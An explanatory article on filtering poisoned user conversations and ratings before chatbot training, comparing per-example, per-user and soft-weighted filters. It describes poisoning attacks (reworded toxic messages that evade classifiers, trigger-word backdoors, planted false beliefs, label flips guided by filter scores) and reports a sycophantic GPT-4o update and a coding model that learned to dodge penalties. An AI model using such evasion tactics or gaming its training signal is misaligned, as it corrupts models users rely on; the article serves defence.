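# Filtering poisoned conversational training data by user, by example and by soft weighting

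## Training chatbots on what their users say

Companies improve their chatbots partly by training them on conversations with users. Most users ask real questions and rate the answers honestly, but some type abuse or mark bad answers as good. A model trained on these users' contributions can get worse or learn a behaviour that one of them wanted to teach it. Researchers have built filters that try to find and remove such contributions before training.

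A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. A developer first trains the model on a huge body of text, mostly from the web, and then fine-tunes it, which means adjusting it on a much smaller set of conversations. Hiring people to write those conversations costs money, and they choose different topics from people who use a chatbot by choice. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) argue in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that the best fine-tuning data comes from actual use of the product. Their employer, Meta, had put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022 and collected more than 353,000 conversations from American adults who agreed to share them.

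### From a chat to a training example

The simplest way to use a conversation is to train the model to imitate the human half. The developer treats everything before a person's message as the prompt and trains the model to produce that message. This suits conversations in which both sides play the same role. It makes little sense for an assistant, since a person who types instructions does not want instructions back. Imitation also gives a hostile user the most power, because the model learns to produce that user's exact words. The user cannot control the bot's side of the exchange or how many other people's messages go into the training set.

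Developers can also train a chatbot on users' ratings. Many chatbots show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each response, and researchers call these ratings organic feedback when they come from ordinary users rather than paid annotators. In preference tuning, the developer trains the model to make well-rated responses more likely and badly rated ones less likely. Xu and colleagues used a method called Cringe loss, which goes through a badly rated response piece by piece. For each piece, it picks an alternative to which the model already assigns a high probability, and trains the model to make that alternative more likely than the original.

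*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies a hostile user who chooses the prompt and rates the response, while the model always writes the response itself. The user can still steer the response a long way through the prompt. Hillel and colleagues planted false claims in a model using only one user's prompts and votes, although developers have widely regarded this kind of access as low-risk.

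Few users rate responses. Only 19% of the BlenderBot 3 conversations that Xu and colleagues analysed contained even one thumbs up or thumbs down. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, on the rated responses to predict whether people would rate a new one as good. It can then score every response in the logs, rated or not, and the chatbot learns from those scores. A hostile user controls a few of the labels that the reward model learns from, and cannot choose which responses it later scores. But if enough false labels remain in its training data, the reward model will repeat the error when it scores everyone's conversations, including those of people who never rated anything.

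Xu and colleagues compared these approaches on a small version of BlenderBot 3. They measured the share of its responses that a reward model scored as good, and the word overlap (on a scale of 0 to 100) between its responses and those written by lab members.

| Added to the training data | Scored as good | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| All human messages, imitated | 79.0% | 15.27 |
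| Users' ratings, used directly | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| Scores from a reward model trained on users' ratings | 89.5% | 16.78 |

Training the model to imitate all users made it worse, as one would expect when the human messages include a good deal of abuse. The comparison slightly disadvantages imitation, which learns from the users' side of the conversation, because the test concerned the bot's side. It also slightly favors training with a reward model, because the reward model used for scoring had learned partly from the same users' ratings. On word overlap, which avoids that problem, the gain over the original model was slight. Still, the same ratings helped more when used to train a reward model than when used directly. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model extending the sparse labels, smoothing out their errors, or both.

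### Helpers, trolls and ordinary mistakes

Poisoned data is training data that someone supplies to make a model worse or to plant a behaviour in it. An earlier paper by much of the same Meta group, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), divides users into helpers, who write and rate in good faith, and trolls, who supply false labels or harmful messages through malice or carelessness. A part-time troll mislabels only some of their examples, which Ju and colleagues take to be the typical case. Trolls were common in the BlenderBot 3 deployment, where about 30% of participants held adversarial or toxic conversations.

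Suppose ten people each rate ten responses. Eight are helpers who rate everything correctly. The other two are part-time trolls who each give false ratings to eight of their ten responses, so 16 of the 100 ratings are poisoned. A filter removes 20 ratings, 12 of which are poisoned. Its precision, the share of removed ratings that were poisoned, is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Its recall, the share of poisoned ratings that it removed, is 12 out of 16, or 75%. Low precision means the developer loses honest data (here, eight sound ratings), and low recall means poisoned data remains (here, four false ratings). A filter can reach perfect recall by deleting everything, so neither number is very informative without the other.

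Wrong labels are an old problem in machine learning, with a large literature on how to handle them. Ju and colleagues point out that most of this work assumes errors that fall at random or depend on the item, as when annotators mislabel a confusing sentence. It seldom accounts for who made the error. Trolls' errors don't fit this assumption.

One difference between trolls and careless raters is intent. Random mistakes tend to cancel out. If a fifth of raters misjudge a plainly rude response, the other four-fifths outvote them, and mistakes on the next response may well point the other way. A troll's errors can all push in one direction. They can also be concentrated where the model is weakest, for example on cruel messages that contain no swear words.

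The other difference helps the defender. In the example above, all 16 false ratings came from two people. If they had been ordinary mistakes scattered over ten users, each user would have made one or two, and nobody's record would have stood out.

### What companies collect now

The standard cautionary case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that day that Microsoft had presented Tay as a bot that would get smarter the more people talked to it. Two days later Peter Lee, the company's head of research, published an apology. He wrote that Microsoft was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", according to Vanian (2016) in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Lee blamed a coordinated attack by some users on a vulnerability, which he did not describe. Tay is therefore weaker evidence about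 training than its fame suggests, because a bot can also repeat what somebody has just typed without having been trained on it.

Training on users' chats has since become normal. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025 and concluded that all six appear to train on chats by default. But Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, records that until Anthropic revised its policy in late August 2025, it trained on chats with its assistant, Claude, only if users had switched the setting on. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes the new arrangement as a choice that users make at sign-up or in a pop-up window.

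Ratings often reach the training set even when chats do not. OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. But under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or down, the entire conversation may be used for training. Google's rule for its Gemini assistant is similar. A user can switch off the setting that lets Google train on their activity, but if they then submit feedback, Google may use it and the last 24 hours of their chats to improve its machine-learning technology, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Microsoft trains on conversations with its consumer Copilot unless the user opts out. GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, began on 24 April 2026 to train its coding assistant on individual users' inputs, outputs and thumbs ratings unless they object. OpenAI and GitHub exclude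 business customers by default, so the data comes mostly from consumer accounts, which are the easiest for a troll to open.

Filtering by user requires knowing which data came from the same user. Anthropic cuts the link between a rating and the user's ID before using the rating, and does not combine it with that person's other conversations, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. Google disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to outside reviewers. OpenAI's contractors review real ChatGPT conversations with the usernames removed, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026). These are sensible privacy protections, but they make it harder for whoever handles the data to notice that ten strange ratings came from one person, unless the company screens its users before it cuts the link. OpenAI and Anthropic both tell users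 that they reduce or obscure personal information in the data, but neither mentions in these notices any screening for people who rate in bad faith.

A company can retrain a model on its users' reactions within hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI model, does this with its Composer model. The company collects users' reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), runs a set of automatic tests and releases the result. The whole cycle takes about five hours. In a trial on Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports a cycle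 of an hour and a half to two hours for the company's autocomplete model, which handles over 400 million requests a day. Users don't have to rate its suggestions separately, because accepting or rejecting one already counts as a rating. A person could read only a tiny fraction of that data before the next release, so any filter has to be automatic.

Cursor also found that discarding training examples can change what a model learns, even when no troll is involved. Its Composer model often has to call a tool, for instance to read a file, and the engineers at first threw away every example in which the call was malformed. Composer learned to make malformed calls on tasks it would probably fail, because it was never penalized for the discarded examples. The engineers fixed this by keeping the malformed calls and counting them as failures.

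### When honest ratings mislead

Users can make a model behave worse even when none of them are trolls. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

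OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest explanation. OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. Before the release, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but this offered little reassurance because thumbs ratings were among the trial's measures. OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers had said it felt slightly off.

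It is unclear how much users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the model's flattery. The April 2025 update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. But if the diagnosis is roughly right, it shows a limit of every filter aimed at trolls. Such filters look for people whose ratings differ from what the rest of the data would predict. In this case the harmful ratings would have come from the ordinary majority, and the outliers would have been those who marked flattery down.

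### Message, author or weight

A developer who suspects that some of the data is bad has to decide how much to discard. The narrowest option is to remove only the suspicious message or rating and keep everything else from the same person. In the example of the ten raters, a perfect filter of this kind would remove the 16 false ratings and keep all the others. But it would have to identify each false rating in isolation, and a single false thumbs-up looks much like an honest difference of taste.

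Discarding all of a user's ratings is cruder than filtering them one by one but, with trolls, often easier. Removing both trolls deletes 20 ratings, 16 of them poisoned and four sound, for a precision of 80% and a recall of 100%. The loss of sound ratings rises steeply if the developer mistakes a helper with unusual opinions for a troll, because all ten of that helper's ratings are then deleted.

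The developer can also keep the suspect data but give it less weight. If a troll's rating counts a quarter as much as a helper's, the trolls' 16 false ratings count as four. The poisoned data still has some effect, but a wrongly suspected helper's ratings also still count for a quarter of their normal weight.

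## Filters that judge one message at a time

A filter that looks at a single message or rating can check whether the user's label fits the text, or it can ignore the label and check the text for signs of harm. These approaches catch different trolls. A check for harm misses a false thumbs-up on a polite but wrong answer, because the text contains no harmful words, and a check of labels misses abuse that comes without a rating, as it often does.

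### Checking labels against predictions

Ju and colleagues studied a simple version of the problem. Each user supplies messages and marks each one safe or unsafe. The developer uses them to train a classifier, which here means a model that sorts messages into those two groups. Some of the marks are false, and the developer has no clean copy to compare them with. Per-example removal therefore uses the data to check itself. If a model trained on other examples predicts "unsafe" and the user wrote "safe", the label is suspect. The procedure has four steps:

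1. The developer sets aside a small validation set and splits the remaining data into k parts, or folds. For each fold, the developer trains a model on all the other folds, and stops when its performance on the validation set stops improving. This is known as early stopping.
2. Each model predicts the labels of the fold it did not train on. Where the prediction and the user's label disagree, the developer either removes the example or flips its label to match the prediction. The folds, joined together again, make up a corrected training set.
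3. The validation set came from the same users and has false labels of its own. The developer trains another model on the corrected training set and uses it to correct the validation set in the same way.
4. The developer trains the final classifier on the corrected training set, and uses the corrected validation set to decide when to stop.

In the earlier example of ten people who gave 100 ratings, 16 of them false, five folds would hold 20 ratings each. Each judging model would train on 80 ratings, about 13 of them false, and would have to learn the right rule from the other 67.

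The folds are necessary because models memorize. A model trained on a false label will often repeat it, so the prediction matches the label and the filter misses the error. Stopping training early also limits memorization. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues observe in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* that image-recognition networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones, so a model stopped early has learned the general pattern but fewer of the exceptions.

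Arazo and colleagues built a filter on this observation that needs no folds and only one training run, compared with k + 2 for per-example removal. During training, they track the loss on each example, which measures how far the model's prediction is from the label. They then fit two overlapping curves to the losses, one for correct labels and one for wrong ones, and use them to estimate the probability that a given label is wrong. Both methods assume that wrong labels are harder to learn than right ones, which is fair for careless raters but a poor assumption when trolls all make the same false claim.

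### Judges trained on polluted data

The judging models learn from the same users whose labels they judge. In Ju and colleagues' main test, half the users were trolls who flipped 80% of their labels, so about 40% of all labels were false. Per-example removal still found 68% of the false labels. Of the examples it removed, 57% had false labels, compared with about 40% for random removal.

These figures may also explain why removing examples worked better than flipping their labels. Each training set had 200 examples, about 80 of them mislabelled. At that precision and recall, the filter flags about 95 examples, of which 54 have false labels and 41 have correct ones. Removing them leaves 105 examples, a quarter of them mislabelled. Flipping them corrects 54 labels but makes 41 correct ones false, so a third of the 200 labels are false. Flipping reduces the number of false labels only when more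 than half of the flagged ones are false, and here only slightly more than half were. In Ju and colleagues' test, the final classifier's error rate was 19% after removal and 23% after flipping, against 31% with no filter.

Ju and colleagues deliberately kept their training sets small to make an otherwise easy task hard. Their classifier had 128 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. A current language model can already recognize a lot of abuse and would have less to learn from the polluted labels, so the same procedure might well work better today.

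A bigger model would not necessarily help when the false labels are all wrong in the same way. Suppose trolls submit only cruel messages that contain no swear words, and mark them all safe. The judging models learn to label such messages safe, so they accept the trolls' labels and treat a helper's correct "unsafe" label on a similar message as false. In Ju and colleagues' version of this attack, per-example removal found 12% of the false labels, with a precision of 29%. They suspect it did poorly partly because the training data contained no correctly labelled messages of this kind.

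Many filters look for outliers, which are training examples unlike the rest. Some measure how far an example lies from its nearest neighbours, and others flag examples with a high loss. A third kind uses singular-value decomposition to find the main directions in which the data varies, then flags examples that fit them badly. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2022) presents three attacks that got past a broad range of these filters with poisoned data amounting to 3% of the training set.

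The attacks exploit outlier filters' use of the data being filtered to define what is normal. Poisoned examples that sit close together don't look isolated, because each has the others as neighbours. Training on a tight group also shifts the model towards fitting that group, which lowers the loss on its members. The loss filter is the most similar to per-example removal, since both flag labels that disagree with the predictions of a model trained on the data. Holding out one fold at a time gives little protection against a tight group. With five folds, the model used to check a false label has still been trained on about four-fifths of the other examples in its group.

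Koh and colleagues attacked simple linear classifiers and gave their attacker many advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data and the test set. A chatbot user knows far less, so the result is weak evidence about how often such attacks would succeed in practice. It is still good evidence that an example's ordinary appearance is a poor guide to whether it is poisoned.

### Trusting the label only in part

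Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, proposed diluting doubtful labels instead of removing them. In ordinary training, the target is 1 for the label that the user chose and 0 for every other label. In soft bootstrapping, the target is a blend: β times the user's label plus (1 − β) times the model's own current prediction. The developer picks β, a number between 0 and 1, and training then minimizes the loss

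L = −Σₖ [β·tₖ + (1 − β)·qₖ] · log qₖ

Here tₖ is 1 if the user chose label k and 0 if not, and qₖ is the probability the model currently gives label k. Reed and colleagues print this formula without the leading minus sign, as do Ju and colleagues. This is a slip, because a model that minimized the printed version would learn to give the user's label a probability near zero.

Suppose a troll marks a cruel message as safe, and the model gives "safe" a probability of 10%. Ordinary training sets the target for "safe" at 1, and the loss is 2.30. With β at 0.8, the target drops to 0.82 and the loss to 1.91. With β at 0.95, the target is 0.955 and the loss is 2.20. In both cases, the troll's label still pushes the model towards "safe", but less strongly than in ordinary training.

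Multiplying out the bracket shows what the method does:

L = β × (ordinary loss) + (1 − β) × (entropy of the prediction)

Entropy measures how uncertain the model's prediction is, so the extra term rewards confident predictions. If the model already leans against a troll's label, the term pushes it further from that label, but if it has already learned the trolls' errors, the term reinforces them. Reed and colleagues warned that too much scepticism about labels risks "ending up with a delusional agent".

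Their soft version brought modest gains on ordinary classification. When they scrambled the labels of handwritten digits according to a fixed pattern, soft bootstrapping with β at 0.95 did only slightly better overall than standard training. On recognizing emotions in photographs of faces, it raised accuracy from 85.3% to 85.6%. A "hard" version, which replaces the predicted probabilities with the model's single most likely label, reached 86.8%.

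Soft bootstrapping raised the average precision score from 30.9 to 43.6 for finding people in photographs where annotators had left many of them unmarked. Missing labels resemble the many chatbot responses that nobody rates more closely than the ones that trolls rate falsely.

Using the same β for everyone also dilutes a helper's obviously correct label as much as a troll's. *L2B* (2022) argues that a fixed β chosen by hand does not stop a model from fitting wrong labels and can make the corrections worse. It instead uses a small validation set to guide training.

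### Using a few clean ratings to correct the rest

The filter can check ratings against a small trusted set that the trolls have not touched. A company could get this set by having experts re-rate a sample of responses, or by asking several people to rate the same response. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use such a set in *CleanRM* to train a reward model on noisy ratings without discarding any.

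CleanRM assumes that some responses attract more wrong ratings than others. Most people will recognize that a response with the wrong appointment time is bad, but honest raters disagree about whether a response offering practical advice is better than one offering sympathy. CleanRM therefore estimates two error rates for each response: μ, the chance that a good response gets a thumbs down, and ν, the chance that a bad one gets a thumbs up.

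If the developer knew these rates, the correction would be simple algebra. Write ℓ(up) for the loss when the reward model trains towards "good", and ℓ(down) for the loss when it trains towards "bad". CleanRM replaces them with

- for a thumbs up: [(1 − ν)·ℓ(up) − μ·ℓ(down)] / (1 − μ − ν)
- for a thumbs down: [(1 − μ)·ℓ(down) − ν·ℓ(up)] / (1 − μ − ν)

Suppose that on some kind of response, users never mark down a good one but give 40% of the bad ones a thumbs up. Then μ is 0 and ν is 0.4. A thumbs up keeps its ordinary loss, and a thumbs down gets a loss of [ℓ(down) − 0.4·ℓ(up)] / 0.6. Bad responses receive 60% thumbs down and 40% thumbs up, so the ℓ(up) terms cancel on average. The average loss is then ℓ(down), the same as if every rating were honest, even though the false ratings are still in the data.

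The system uses the clean ratings to estimate μ and ν, which is the difficult part. A small network takes each prompt and response and predicts the two rates. From these predictions and the observed rating, the system estimates the true rating. It then adjusts the network to bring the estimated ratings closer to the clean ones. To compare the two sets, it uses optimal transport, which measures the smallest total mismatch possible when pairing one collection of items with another. The mismatch is greater when the ratings differ or the texts are unlike each other, so an estimate has to agree with clean ratings of similar responses.

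Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on three public datasets. They kept 5% of the training ratings clean and flipped some of the others, at rates that varied with the response. The table gives R² on clean test data. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score means worse than that.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
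|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy ratings, no correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best of 20 rival methods (TrainRef) | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Most of the benefit came from estimating a separate error rate for each response. Clean ratings alone were not enough. One method that used none came within 0.012 of TrainRef, which used them, on all three datasets. CleanRM also had the lowest mean squared error throughout, though several other methods beat it on mean absolute error, which gives less weight to large errors. The improvement carried over to language models trained with the reward models. For Qwen3-8B, an open language model, the safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 0.794 with CleanRM and 0.665 with uncorrected ratings.

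Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on wrong ratings generated by a model, not on ratings from trolls trying to defeat the correction. Their proof also requires μ + ν to be below 1 for every response. If trolls supply nearly all the ratings on some narrow topic and reverse each one, the sum goes above 1, and a thumbs up becomes evidence that the response is bad. A clean sample of 5% might contain few or no ratings on that topic to reveal the problem.

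### Looking inside the model

Some recent filters examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a text. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) apply this to preference pairs, in which a rater chose one of two responses and rejected the other. They train a reward model on about 102,000 safety-related pairs. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, then breaks the reward model's activations into 16,384 features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognizable theme, such as refusing a dangerous request.

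Shi and colleagues looked for the features that differed most between chosen and rejected responses. They had GPT-4o rate how relevant these features were to safety and kept 32 with the top rating. A preference pair scores higher if its chosen response activates the safe features more strongly, and the unsafe ones less strongly, than its rejected response. A low score suggests the rater picked the more dangerous answer. Dropping a small number of the lowest-scoring pairs improved the reward model's results on safety tests.

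An attacker could use the same scores. When Shi and colleagues reversed the labels on a small number of the highest-scoring pairs, the reward model became much worse at judging safety, while its score for ordinary chat hardly changed. The filter also shares a weakness with per-example removal. The reward model that supplies the activations has trained on the preferences being inspected, so if enough of them are false, its representation of a safe response will be wrong too.

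Another option is to rank examples by their effect on the finished model. *Concept Influence* (2026) estimates how much each training example pushes a model towards a trait such as sycophancy, and checks the ranking by removing examples and retraining. It uses datasets in which half the examples are bad, a much larger share than most developers would expect in their users' chats.

A filter can also remove only part of a message. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), the researchers altered a small part of the fine-tuning and preference data to teach a model an unwanted trait, and mild poisoning was enough to do so. They then tried several remedies, which kept the model from learning the trait. One was to delete only the tokens (words or fragments of words) that carried the trait and train on the rest. This loses very little honest data, but the researchers had planted the trait themselves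 and knew what to look for. They consider removing whole examples more suitable when the aim is to stop a model from learning to give harmful responses.

### Reading the text for toxicity

The most familiar content filter is a toxicity classifier, which estimates how likely a message is to be abusive. It suits a chatbot that learns by imitating its users, but is less suitable for training a safety classifier, which needs correctly labeled toxic messages. Its main advantage over per-example removal is that it was trained on other people's data, so the current users cannot corrupt it.

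Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, tested how much protection this gives. They used two chatbots. DD-BART was a 140-million-parameter language model they had trained on everyday dialogues. The other was a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot, an ancestor of BlenderBot 3. Its makers had fine-tuned it on conversations chosen to show empathy and other good qualities. Exposing people to the attack would have been unethical, so other chatbots played both the honest and the hostile users. The researchers generated 24,000 conversations for each bot and retrained it on the users' messages.

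In the main test, a hostile user wrote toxic messages in 30% of the conversations. After retraining, the researchers gave each bot 1,000 toxic prompts and 1,000 ordinary ones and counted the toxic responses. DD-BART gave toxic responses to 60.5% of the toxic prompts and 22.0% of the ordinary ones, while BlenderBot did so for 40.1% and 7.6%. After the same retraining without an attack, all four figures were below 1%.

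Weeks and colleagues then repeated the training with a filter that removed messages flagged as toxic. They tried their own classifier and Perspective API, a widely used content-moderation service. They also tested an adaptive attacker, who reworded the toxic messages until a different, publicly available classifier no longer flagged them. This attacker needed no access to the developer's filter.

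| Toxic responses to toxic prompts | No filter | Own classifier | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD-BART, plain attack | 60.5% | 5.9% | 10.9% |
| DD-BART, reworded attack | 56.8% | 36.7% | 31.0% |
| BlenderBot, plain attack | 40.1% | 2.2% | 10.8% |
| BlenderBot, reworded attack | 33.8% | 15.8% | 13.1% |

Against the plain attack, the researchers' own classifier cut toxic responses by at least 90% for both bots. Rewording the attack made it slightly weaker, but the classifier then cut toxic responses by only about a third for DD-BART and about half for BlenderBot. On ordinary prompts, the filter had reduced both bots' toxic response rates to zero against the plain attack, but with the reworded attack the rates were 8.0% for DD-BART and 1.6% for BlenderBot.

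The filter probably did better against the plain attack than it would in practice, because Weeks and colleagues used the same classifier to select the attacker's most toxic messages, filter the training data and count the toxic responses afterwards. As a filter it found about 96% of the toxic messages, but on a standard test set of Wikipedia comments its recall was only 66%. Perspective API, which was not used to design the attack, gives a better idea of what a developer could expect. At its recommended threshold of 0.9 it caught just 17.3% of the toxic messages, so the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.5 to get the results in the table. For the reworded attack they also retrained the classifier that counted toxic responses, so small differences between the plain and reworded figures are hard to interpret.

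A toxicity classifier also misses kinds of abuse it has not learned to recognize. When Weeks and colleagues trained one only on insults, its recall fell from 97% to 70% on the messages sent to DD-BART, and from 96% to 60% on those sent to BlenderBot. A developer doesn't know in advance whether the next attacker will use insults, threats or sexual harassment.

Checking the bot's responses as well as its training data helped somewhat. Weeks and colleagues had each bot produce 20 candidate responses and discarded the toxic ones. Under the reworded attack, this reduced DD-BART's toxic responses from 36.7% to 18.2%, but BlenderBot's only from 15.8% to 13.7%.

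The researchers also tested backdoors, in which the poisoned data trains a bot to give toxic replies only when a certain word appears. Without a filter, the trigger word worked on DD-BART 89.6% of the time. The training filter cut that rate to 0.02%, since removing most of the poisoned messages was enough to break the link between the word and the toxic replies. Rewording the poisoned messages to get past the filter brought the rate back up to 46.6%. Against BlenderBot, the reworded backdoor worked only 2.8% of the time, because 16.5% of the messages that got past the attacker's practice classifier also got past the real one.

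The filters that Weeks and colleagues tested judged each message without considering who sent it, even though the attacker wrote toxic messages at every available turn of the conversations chosen for the main attack. Rewording did not hide all of these messages, so a developer who tracked accounts could have used the ones the filters caught to find the rest.

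## Filters that judge a user's whole record

Ju and colleagues also proposed three filters that take a user's whole record into account. All three start with the k-fold predictions used in per-example removal.

### Removing the user

Per-user removal adds up the comparisons for each person:

1. The developer obtains these held-out predictions for every example. The code that Ju and colleagues published uses three folds.
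2. For each user, the developer counts the labels that disagree with the predictions and divides by the number of labels that the user supplied.
3. If the result exceeds a threshold, θ, the developer deletes everything from that user. Otherwise the developer keeps everything, including the labels that disagreed.

With θ at 0.5, the filter discards all ten labels from a user who disagrees with the judging model on six of them, but keeps all ten if the user disagrees on only five. Helpers therefore keep their labels when the judging model makes occasional mistakes, but so do trolls who disagree with it on half their labels or fewer.

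How the developer assigns examples to folds matters more here than in per-example removal. If a troll has ten labels and the developer assigns examples to three folds at random, about six of the other nine labels help train the model that judges each one. When all ten make the same false claim, this training makes the model less likely to flag them. Keeping each user's examples in one fold avoids this, but two trolls with the same aim can still make each other's labels look correct.

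### Removing the user, then single examples

Ju and colleagues call per-user removal "quite extreme", because part-time trolls also supply some good data. Their second method, per-user+example removal, deletes users above θ, then the disagreeing labels of everyone who remains. A remaining user with four disagreements out of ten labels keeps the other six.

The second step catches some of the false labels that the first lets through, so the developer can set a higher θ and expel fewer people. But helpers now lose every label on which the judging model is wrong, just as they do under per-example removal.

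### Soft PURR

The third method, soft per-user robust removal (soft PURR), judges each example partly on its own merits and partly on the user's other examples:

score(x) = α·f(x) + (1 − α)·g(the user's other examples)

Here f(x) is the probability that the held-out model assigns to the user's label. If the model gives a message a 60% chance of being unsafe, f is 0.6 for a user who marked it unsafe and 0.4 for one who marked it safe. The function g is the average of f over the user's other examples. The developer chooses α between 0 and 1 and removes every example that scores below a cutoff.

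For example, two users each send a message with f = 0.6, and α is 0.5. The first user's other messages average 0.9, so the message scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. The second user's other messages average 0.3, so the message scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. With a cutoff of 0.5, the developer keeps the first user's message and removes the second user's, although the model assigned the same confidence to both labels.

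The formula effectively gives each user a personal cutoff for f. In this example, a message needs an f of only 0.1 to be kept if the user's other messages average 0.9, but 0.7 if they average 0.3. The filter is therefore very lenient toward users with good records, even when the model rates a label as almost certainly wrong.

Although the score is soft, the filter either keeps an example at full weight or removes it. An example that scores 0.51 stays in the training set, and one that scores 0.49 is removed. Soft bootstrapping instead keeps every example and dilutes its label.

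Setting α to 1 removes the user's record from the formula. With a cutoff of 0.5 and two possible labels, the result is per-example removal. Ju and colleagues write that α = 0 in this case, but that contradicts their formula.

Very low values of α can reverse the ranking of a user's messages. Each message is left out of its own average, so the user's least credible message has the highest average, and at α = 0 it also gets the highest score. It follows algebraically that a user's more credible messages outrank the less credible ones only if α is above 1/n, where n is the number of messages from that user. This threshold is 0.1 for ten messages and 0.5 for two, so at α = 0.5 a user's two messages always get the same score. A user with a single message has no other messages to average.

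### Ten labels per user

In an idealised comparison of the methods, every user supplies ten labels, the average in Ju and colleagues' experiments. Helpers always label correctly, and each of a troll's labels has an 80% chance of being false. The judging model is wrong 20% of the time, independently for each label. The developer sets θ at 0.5 and so removes users with six or more disagreements.

A helper's label disagrees with the prediction only when the model is wrong, so the probability of disagreement, p, is 0.2. A troll's label disagrees when the label is false and the model is right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or when the label is true and the model is wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so p is 0.68.

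The chance of exactly k disagreements in ten labels follows the binomial formula:

P(k) = C(10, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k labels out of ten. For six disagreements it is 210, so the chance that a helper has exactly six is 210 × 0.2⁶ × 0.8⁴, or 0.55%. The same formula gives the other values.

| Disagreements out of ten | Helper | Troll |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.55% | 21.8% |
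| 7 | 0.08% | 26.4% |
| 8 | 0.01% | 21.1% |
| 9 | under 0.01% | 9.9% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 2.1% |
| 6 or more | 0.6% | 81% |

Per-user removal removes 81% of trolls and 0.6% of helpers. A judging model that is wrong one time in five would be unreliable on any single label, but it rarely makes six mistakes on the same helper.

The 19% of trolls who escape removal supply about seven false labels each, slightly fewer than the average of eight, because trolls who happen to give more correct labels are more likely to escape. This leaves about 1.3 false labels per troll, averaged over all trolls (0.187 × 7.0). Per-example removal leaves 1.6, because the model fails to detect a fifth of the average troll's eight false labels.

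Combining the two steps leaves about 0.5 false labels. Each troll who escapes the first step has about 5.4 labels that agree with the model. Half of these are false, because a troll is as likely to supply a false label that the model accepts (0.8 × 0.2) as a true one that it accepts (0.2 × 0.8). That makes 2.7 false labels per escaped troll, and 0.187 × 2.7 is about 0.5.

Soft PURR needs probabilities as well as right and wrong answers. In the table below, the model assigns 80% probability to whichever label it predicts, α is 0.3 and the cutoff is 0.5. The last column assumes that half of all users are trolls.

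| Method | False labels left per troll | Helpers' labels lost | False share of remaining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 8.0 | 0% | 40% |
| Per-example removal | 1.6 | 20% | 14% |
| Per-user removal | 1.3 | 0.6% | 11% |
| Soft PURR | 1.0 | 5% | 9% |
| Per-user+example removal | 0.5 | 20% | 6% |

Per-user removal beats per-example removal on every measure here. The combined method produces the cleanest data but discards a fifth of the helpers' contributions. Soft PURR falls in between because it keeps a disputed label if at least seven of the user's other nine labels agree with the model.

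That result depends heavily on α. At α = 0.5, a disputed label in this example would reach the cutoff only if all nine others agreed, and soft PURR would behave almost exactly like per-example removal.

### Where real data differ

The judging model may be much worse than the example assumes. In Ju and colleagues' main test of per-example removal, the model wrongly flagged about a third of the correct labels and missed about a third of the false ones. If the example's error rate rises from a fifth to a third, per-user removal catches only 63% of trolls and wrongly removes 7.7% of helpers. It also leaves slightly more false labels per troll than per-example removal (2.8 against 2.7), although per-example removal then discards a third of helpers' labels.

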